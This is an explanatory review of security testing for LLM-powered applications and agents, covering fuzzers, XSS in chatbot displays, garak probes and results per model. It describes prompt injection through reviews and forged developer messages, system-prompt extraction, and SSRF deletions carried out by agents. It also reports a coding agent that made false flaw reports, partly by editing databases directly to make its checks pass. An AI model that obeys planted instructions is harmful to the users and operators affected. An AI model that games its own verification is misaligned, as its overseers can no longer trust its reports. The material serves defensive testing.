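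ChainFuzzer begins with tools whose input can reach a sink, and looks for other tools that could supply that input. It links two tools if the first returns something the second accepts, such as a web address, or saves data that the second can read later. An agent would be unlikely to use many of these combinations for a real task, so a language model discards those.

ChainFuzzer must then get the agent to use the tools in the right order. It writes a prompt, runs it and compares what the agent did with the intended sequence. If the agent tried to run a file that did not exist, for example, ChainFuzzer adds an instruction to create the file first. It accepts a prompt after five successful runs in a row. In a sample of 200 sequences, the first prompts worked in 27% of runs and the revised ones in 95%.

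ChainFuzzer then places a test input in the user's message or in outside content the agent reads, and checks what happens at the sink. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer varies the form of the input and tries again. Without this last step, it found 132 flaws instead of 365.

The full test covered 20 agents with 998 tools between them. ChainFuzzer reported 365 flaws in 19 of the agents, 302 of which needed more than one tool. In 140 cases, the test input came from outside content rather than from the user.

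ChainFuzzer found 365 flaws and AgentFuzz found 34, but these counts don't show that ChainFuzzer is ten times better. Only 199 of the tools contained a reachable sink, so many of the 365 flaws must end at the same tool as another flaw. Adding a proper check to one such tool might fix several flaws at once. For the same reason, some of the 302 may share a sink with a flaw that a simpler test would have found. Wu and colleagues do not break the results down by sink.

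The oracles also vary in strictness. For code injection, ChainFuzzer has to observe an effect of the test code. For command injection, which accounts for 121 of the flaws, the test input only has to influence the command that reaches the sink. This looser standard might count a command that would have failed, or one that the agent was supposed to let the user run.

That second possibility matters because the collection includes OpenClaw, whose purpose is to run commands for its owner. A user who tells their own OpenClaw to run a command is not attacking anyone, but the same request to a company's public agent could be an attack. User messages triggered 225 of the flaws, so how serious those flaws are depends on who can send messages to the agent. The paper reports no confirmations from developers, which might have settled some of these cases.

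The paper doesn't give a precision for the 365 flaws or any measure of recall. It reports that 183 of 200 sampled tool sequences (91.5%) were correct, but that measures an earlier step, and a correct sequence can still be harmless.

### Three tools on the same 35 flaws

He et al. tested TaintP2X, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz on 35 known flaws. TaintP2X found 27 (77% recall), LLMSmith 17 (49%) and AgentFuzz seven (20%). But LLMSmith and AgentFuzz could not analyse many of the cases. The table separates these from the flaws that a tool examined but missed.

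| Kind of flaw | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection (22) | 17 found, 5 missed | 3 found, 1 missed, 18 not analysed | 18 found, 4 missed |
| SQL injection (7) | 7 not analysed | 3 found, 4 not analysed | 4 found, 3 missed |
| File access (4) | 4 not analysed | 4 missed | 4 found |
| SSRF (2) | 2 not analysed | 1 found, 1 not analysed | 1 found, 1 missed |

LLMSmith could analyse only the 22 code injection flaws. It found 17 of them and TaintP2X found 18, so the two were almost equal on the problem LLMSmith was designed for.

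AgentFuzz could analyse 12 of the 35 flaws. Of the other 23, 19 were in LangChain and LlamaIndex, which are frameworks that developers build into other programs. AgentFuzz needs a running application that accepts prompts, and a framework doesn't provide one. A tester could write a small application around the vulnerable function and run AgentFuzz on that, but the comparison counts every failed set-up as a missed flaw.

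Four of AgentFuzz's five other misses involved files, which are not on its list of sinks. That leaves eight flaws that it could both run and recognise, of which it found seven and TaintP2X found six. Eight cases are too few to show which tool is better, but they don't suggest that AgentFuzz is far worse at finding the flaws it was designed for.

The failed set-ups matter when choosing a tool. TaintP2X needs only the code, so its developers could scan thousands of projects. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had to prepare each of their 20 agents by hand. A company with one agent might well accept that work to get reports it can trust, but a website that hosts thousands of projects could not prepare each one by hand.

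The choice of flaws also affects the result. Seventeen of the 35 came from the LLMSmith and AgentFuzz papers, which should have helped those two tools. LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vanna account for 24, so a tool that handles these three projects well gets a high score. The set counts JFrog's Vanna flaw twice, once under each of its CVE numbers. Since every case is a real flaw, the test can't measure how many false alarms each tool would raise.

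All four groups chose the programs for their own main tests, mostly popular open-source Python projects. Popular projects attract more security researchers, so their obvious flaws may already be fixed, and a company's private code could be quite different. LLMSmith's precision was 86% in one test and 2.9% in another, which suggests that results can depend heavily on which programs are tested.

Thirteen of ChainFuzzer's 20 agents were also in AgentFuzz's collection, and AgentFuzz had found 31 flaws in those 13. Wu and colleagues do not report running ChainFuzzer on the old versions that AgentFuzz had tested. That would have been a more independent test and would have shown how many of the 31 flaws ChainFuzzer could find.

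### No findings of cross-site scripting

A tool can find a flaw only if the relevant sink is on its list. AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer use the same list. TaintP2X uses a longer one, and the table shows the kinds of sink in its reported findings.

| Sink | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer | TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code and system commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SQL databases | No | Yes | Yes |
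| Network requests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Template engines | No | Yes | None reported |
| Files | No | No | Yes |
| HTML in a browser | No | No | None reported |

He and colleagues name XSS as one of the dangers of trusting a model's reply, but none of their 101 paths or the 35 known flaws is an XSS flaw. These results don't show how common XSS is in the 4,772 projects, because TaintP2X analyses only Python, and the code that displays a chatbot's reply is usually JavaScript. In New API's playground, for example, the unsafe step was in a React component. TaintP2X could have followed a reply through a Python server only until the server sent it to the browser.

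Some Python programs do build web pages on the server, and TaintP2X could probably find XSS in them if its developers made it check the functions that insert text into a page without encoding it. Pages that JavaScript builds in the browser need a separate analysis that must treat responses from the application's own server as untrusted. One possible starting point is TRANSPARENT, a taint analyser for single-page applications, in which JavaScript builds the page. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a paper about a tool similar to TaintP2X but for MCP servers, cites TRANSPARENT.

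An analyser for chat pages would also have to account for how sanitisers are used. If it only checked for a sanitiser somewhere on the path, it would miss the flaw in a page that ran the sanitiser too early, the mistake Escape warned about.

Neither AgentFuzz nor ChainFuzzer checks what a web page does with the application's reply. A fuzzer that did would need a real browser. It could prompt the application for a reply containing a harmless script, then check whether the script ran and in which origin. To find a flaw like Lenovo's, it would also have to log in as a support worker and open the saved conversation.

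## Testing a running application

A tester can find flaws like those at DeepSeek and Lenovo by using the application as a customer would and watching how it responds. Security teams call this black-box testing because the tester does not need to see the code. Positive Security tested its bank's assistant this way.

The tester needs the owner's permission, since even a harmless script may run in the browsers of other customers or staff. A bug bounty programme gives outsiders that permission in advance, within published limits. One flaw in ChatGPT let an attacker create a share link that ran a script in the browser of any signed-in user who opened it. According to the blogger Willison (2026), the script could read the user's private data, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 bounty.

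Testing a separate copy of the application is safer than testing the live system, but the results apply to the live system only if the copy uses the same model, instructions and display code.

### Where text enters and where it ends up

Suppose a shop wants to test its support chatbot. The tester first lists everything the model reads, such as chat messages, uploaded files, order notes and product pages. The tester then lists everywhere the replies go, such as the chat window, the staff console, emails and any tools the model can call.

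Product pages are easy to overlook because their text appears to come from the shop. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. Fifteen could copy text from the site's pages for the chatbot to use, without separating the shop's descriptions from customers' reviews. Anyone who can post a review on such a site may be able to give the model instructions.

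Eight of the plugins also kept the conversation in the visitor's browser and sent it back to the server with each new message, which the chat window did not show. The server did not check the returned conversation, so a visitor could add messages that seemed to come from the chatbot and, in seven of the eight plugins, also from the site's developer. A tester therefore needs to inspect the requests the browser sends as well as type into the chat box.

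A tester can sometimes use existing content, instead of planting text, to find out whether the model reads a source. Kaya and colleagues found complaints in customer reviews already posted on shops' websites and asked each shop's chatbot why the customer had complained. If the chatbot gave details from the review, it had read it.

### Sending harmless markers

The tester then puts a different marker in each source, for example `<b>chat-17</b>` in a chat message and `<b>review-17</b>` in a product review. If "review-17" later appears in bold in the staff console, the tester knows that the text came from the review and that the console treats replies as HTML. If the marker never appears, the model may have left it out, and the console remains untested. The tester can reword the request and try again.

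In June 2026, Quarkslab described a red-team exercise it had run (an authorised attack that imitates a real intruder), which began with a harmless marker and progressed to a serious attack. The testers used a tool called Spikee to send the chatbot a ready-made set of prompts, then checked the replies for odd behaviour. The application did not limit the number of prompts, which made this easier.

The testers asked the model to include a harmless image in its reply, and the image appeared in the chat. This showed that a reply could make the user's browser contact another server, and the image's address could contain a summary of the user's medical data. The testers then asked for a script that opened a pop-up, and it ran. After that, they found the unprotected cookie and the missing ownership check that let them take over an administrator's account.

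Spikee helped with the first of these steps. The cookie and the ownership check did not involve the model, so a tool that only sends prompts and reads replies would not have found them. The original model was no longer available, so the published version uses a different one, and readers cannot tell how often the original complied.

After testing the chat box, the tester repeats the test with markers placed in documents and stored records. This takes two accounts, one to plant the marker and another, with the victim's usual permissions, to open the result. A script that runs only in the first account's browser may be self-XSS. The tester may have to wait for a result, because some chatbot plugins copy a site's pages only at intervals, and a marker in a new review has no effect until the next copy. Afterwards, the tester should remove the markers, including any in the chatbot's stored copy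 of the site.

### Did anything run?

A black-box test also needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the attack succeeded. A suspicious string in the model's reply is a poor oracle for XSS because the page may encode or remove the script, or the browser may block it.

In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding agent access to 50 open-source web applications and their code, and asked it to find XSS flaws and check its own findings. The agent reported 27 flaws, but only 10 were real. In most of the false reports, the agent had downloaded a page, found its test script in the HTML and reported success, although no browser had run the script.

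Requiring the script to run in a browser did not prevent false reports either. In a test of this requirement on 27 of the applications, 10 of the agent's 111 reports were real. The agent often put the script in the page by editing the database or files directly, which an outside attacker could not do. Human testers can make a similar mistake by logging in as an administrator and using a feature that lets administrators write HTML.

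RECEIPT, the researchers' own system, repeats each attack on a fresh copy of the application. One program plays the attacker and can only send web requests, while a separate browser plays the victim. The attacker program receives a random single-use code, and the attack counts only if a script in the victim's browser sends that code back. With this check, the same agent reported 30 flaws in the 50 applications. All 30 were real, and 24 were previously unknown.

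A strict oracle prevents false alarms, but the tester can still miss flaws. RECEIPT found the known XSS flaw in only 16 of 45 targets. Lyu and colleagues also tried three black-box scanners on the first 50 applications, and none found a real flaw. One of them, ZAP, could not get past pages such as the login screen in 19 applications. The tests covered web applications in general, so the figures do not show how well the tools would work on chatbots, but a scanner that cannot log in to a chatbot application will also miss its staff console.

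The table lists oracles for several flaws. Lyu and colleagues suggest the oracles for requests, files and databases, but they tested only the one for XSS.

| Suspected flaw | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | The reply contains a script | A script in the victim's browser reports a random code and the page's origin |
| Requests sent by the server | The agent says it fetched an address | The request arrives at a server the tester controls |
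| Access to forbidden files | The reply names a file | The reply contains a random code that the tester had placed in the file |
| Database commands | The reply contains a command | The database responds after a delay the tester asked for, or contacts the tester's server |
| Code execution | The reply gives the answer to a sum, which the model could have worked out itself | The server's records show that the code ran |

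### What garak tests

garak is an open-source scanner that NVIDIA maintains. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, which send prompts designed to make a model or application fail. A separate component, a detector, then examines each reply. The table covers the probes for web injection, code and database injection and malware writing.

| Probes | What they try to obtain | What the detector looks for |
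|---|---|---|
| Two for XSS | A script, or a link that contains one | The script's text in the reply |
| Six for data leaks | An image or link whose address contains data from the conversation | An address of that kind |
| One for template code | A repeated template containing Python | Template code in the reply |
| One for repeating SQL | A repeated database command | Signs of SQL injection in the reply |
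| One for SQL on a whole system | A change to a database, or its records | The word "SUCCESS" |
| Four for malware | Malicious code, or code useful in malware | Code in any programming language |

All these detectors check only text. Because no browser runs the reply, garak's XSS detector reports only "potential" cross-site scripting. A program that simply repeated its input would probably fail the XSS probe whose prompt contains a script tag, even if no web page displayed its output.

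The malware detector is even broader. Its documentation describes it as "tuned for recall rather than precision", meaning it accepts false alarms to avoid missing code. A model would fail the test if it answered a request for a virus with a harmless program that prints "hello". These probes mainly test whether the model will write code when asked for malware, not whether an application would run that code.

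Garak can test the model or the application, depending partly on what the tester connects it to. *Vulnerability probes*, a page of garak's user guide, describes probes that interact directly with a language model. A tester can also connect garak to a finished application. The results then reflect the developer's instructions and any filters, but not what the application's web page does with the reply.

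AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, lists a garak result for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model that passed the Markdown XSS probe in five of seven attempts. The other two attempts count as failures because of what the model wrote. These results may help a developer choose between models, but they do not show that any application has an XSS flaw.

Only the SQL probe for whole systems is meant to change something outside the model. It is off by default. One of its instructions is to delete every table, and garak's documentation warns against ever using the probe in production. The documentation also calls the word "SUCCESS" "a very weak proxy" and tells testers to check the database's logs.

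Another probe tests an application's virus scanning with EICAR, a harmless test text that antivirus programs recognise. If the text arrives without a warning, garak treats this as a sign that the application does not scan its output, which matters only if the developer intended the application to do so.

A chat page can be unsafe even if garak reports no problems. The bank's filter blocked the best-known XSS test string but missed a less common one, so a scanner that sent only the best-known string would have found nothing. garak is most useful for sending many prompts quickly and finding replies to check in a browser.

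### One application, seven models

A test result also depends on the model behind the application. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian compared seven models on TicketOracle, a concert information site that they built to be vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker chooses where a server sends a request.

TicketOracle's agent has one tool, which fetches any web address the model gives it. The site's administrative pages accept connections only from the server itself, but the agent runs on that server and can open them. In a paper from August 2026, the researchers describe five attacks:

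- **Port check.** The attacker asks the agent to contact a port on the server, to learn whether a program is listening there.
- **Reading records.** The agent fetches users' addresses and phone numbers.
- **Deletion.** The agent opens an address that deletes a user or event, and reports the confirmation.
- **Blind deletion.** The address has the same effect but returns an empty response.
- **Planted review.** The attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and the agent reads it when another user asks about the concert.

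The researchers tried each attack ten times on each model in April 2026. The table shows the number of successes. For the last column, the agent's instructions included a list of permitted addresses and an order to refuse all others.

| Model | Port check | Reading records | Deletion | Blind deletion | Planted review | Planted review, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
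| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original instructions, the attacks succeeded 46 times out of 50 on Llama and never on GPT-5.2. An operator should therefore repeat the tests whenever the model changes, including when a supplier updates a model without changing its name. If the application uses a backup model at busy times, the operator should test that model too.

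Kaya and colleagues found a similar spread between models in a different experiment. They tried to make a simulated shop chatbot post an attacker's link in the company's internal chat, using only an ordinary user message. Three Gemini models posted the link in all 90 tries, while five OpenAI models posted it in two of 150.

Test results also depend on the choice of attack. Gemini never carried out the blind deletion but carried out the ordinary deletion every time, so a tester who had tried only the blind version would have concluded that Gemini would not delete users. The blind version also needs a different way to detect success, because the agent receives an empty response even when the deletion works. The researchers checked the server's log to see whether the request had arrived.

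The stricter instructions stopped all four direct attacks on every model, but the planted review still worked on Llama every time. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the instructions "amplified" the attack on Llama, whose score rose from six to ten. But they also added a false notice to the review saying that the list of permitted addresses had grown, and this change may account for the whole increase.

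A more reliable fix is for the application to build each address itself from a concert's identifier, so the model cannot choose which server to contact. The application should also reject internal addresses and check where any redirect leads.

### How many tries are enough?

Models vary their answers, so an attack may fail several times and then succeed. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance that it fails on all of n independent tries is

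(1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing only failures and missing the flaw. It takes 59 tries to have at least a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

| Success rate per try | Chance of missing it in 5 tries | Chance of missing it in 20 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 1% | 14 |
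| 5% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 299 |

garak sends each prompt five times by default, which is too few to rule out a rare failure of any one prompt. It does send many different prompts, and a weakness that one prompt misses may appear with another.

A success rate of 5% can still be dangerous. An attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If 1,000 customers ask about a product with a malicious review, the attack would work on about 50 of them on average.

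The formula assumes that each try is independent, so the tester should start a new conversation every time. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian made their ten tries in the same conversation, so each answer became part of the input for the next try. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as they repeated the prompt, which suggests that the earlier refusals influenced the later ones. A score of zero out of ten is therefore weaker evidence than ten independent failures, and even those would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

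Even if one prompt fails 59 times, another may succeed. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that simple instructions to ignore earlier instructions no longer worked reliably on newer models. A company that kept reusing such prompts might see its test results improve while its application stayed just as vulnerable.

### Testing the fix

After a fix, the tester should first repeat the attack that worked. But if it now fails, the model may just have refused this time. A developer can remove this uncertainty by temporarily replacing the model with a small program that always returns the marker, such as `<b>hello</b>`. If the chat window, staff console and emails all show the tags as text, they handle that marker safely whatever the model does. One try per display is enough because the program's output never varies.

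The developer should do the same with a harmless script wherever a sanitiser allows some HTML. For an agent like TicketOracle's, the replacement program could always request a forbidden address, and the developer would check that the application blocks the request.

This test requires access to the application's code or settings, so an outside tester may not be able to run it. It does not replace tests with the real model, which can show whether an attacker's text gets through in practice. But it is quick and inexpensive enough to run every time the display code changes, while sending hundreds of prompts to a commercial model takes time and money.

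### An automated tester finds the OpenClaw flaw

Some companies now have AI agents carry out much of a black-box test. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how Hackian, an automated tester from the security company Ethiack, found the token leak in OpenClaw. Ethiack set up its own copy of OpenClaw and gave Hackian the address. Hackian started at 13:21 UTC on 26 January 2026 and confirmed the flaw at 15:05.

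Hackian explored the Control UI and found a source map, a file that links a page's compressed script to the developers' original code. It used the map to work out how the page communicated with the gateway, then found that a link could redirect the login token. A separate component, the Verifier, checked that the attack worked before Hackian reported it.

The test was black-box in that Ethiack gave Hackian only an address, but Hackian still read much of the code because the page published its source map. Testing a product without a published source map might have taken longer. depthfirst found the same leak by analysing OpenClaw's code directly.

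It is less clear how much of the full attack Hackian found alone. Branquinho describes the work as fully autonomous and credits Hackian with discovering the token leak and the missing origin check. But Branquinho writes "we" when explaining how to combine the two flaws to attack a gateway that only the user's computer can reach, so Ethiack's staff may have worked out that part. In the final step, Ethiack's version asked OpenClaw's agent to run the commands, so the model could refuse, whereas depthfirst's script bypassed the model.

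Ethiack reported the flaw that evening, and OpenClaw's developers added a fix to the main code two days later. The result shows that an automated tester can find a serious flaw in a popular product within an afternoon. Hackian's success rate can't be judged from this account, because Ethiack sells the service and Branquinho gives no figures for missed flaws or false alarms.

### How many websites are exposed?

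Kaya and colleagues found the 17 chatbot plugins they studied on 10,417 websites in a public copy of the web from August 2024. By April 2025, the count was 17,474. The eight plugins that accepted a forged conversation were on about 8,000 of the sites in the first count. Some of these sites could not be attacked because they had a plugin's code but no working chatbot. When the researchers checked 200 sites by hand, 125 had a chatbot that answered. If that share holds for the 8,000, about 5,000 were exposed.

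To test the effect of forged conversations, the researchers tried to obtain the system prompts, which are developers' private instructions to the model, of 300 live chatbots that used the most common plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of the chatbots, compared with 56% when the request came with a forged message from the developer. Most of the prompts were close to standard templates and not sensitive, so the leaks did little harm, but a forged message could also misdirect a chatbot that has tools.

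The researchers identified themselves in every request and let site owners opt out. This is a weaker safeguard than getting permission first, and a company that hires a tester should not expect them to try such attacks on other people's sites.

To test for indirect prompt injection, the researchers randomly chose 100 online shops whose working chatbots used the same plugin. Thirty-six displayed customer reviews on their product pages, and 13 of those had chatbots that could repeat details from the reviews. Given the sample size, the true share among such shops could be from about 8% to 21%. The researchers think 13% is an underestimate because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

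These figures measure how easily outsiders can get text to the model. Kaya and colleagues did not test whether the chat windows would run a script, so the figures do not show how many sites have an XSS flaw.

The developer of the most common plugin fixed the forged-conversation flaw after the researchers reported it. About 4,000 of the 8,000 affected sites used that plugin, and its messages pass through the developer's servers, so the fix probably protected those sites without any action by their owners. The second most common plugin, used on about 2,400 sites, remained vulnerable but began to log a warning when it detected such an attack.
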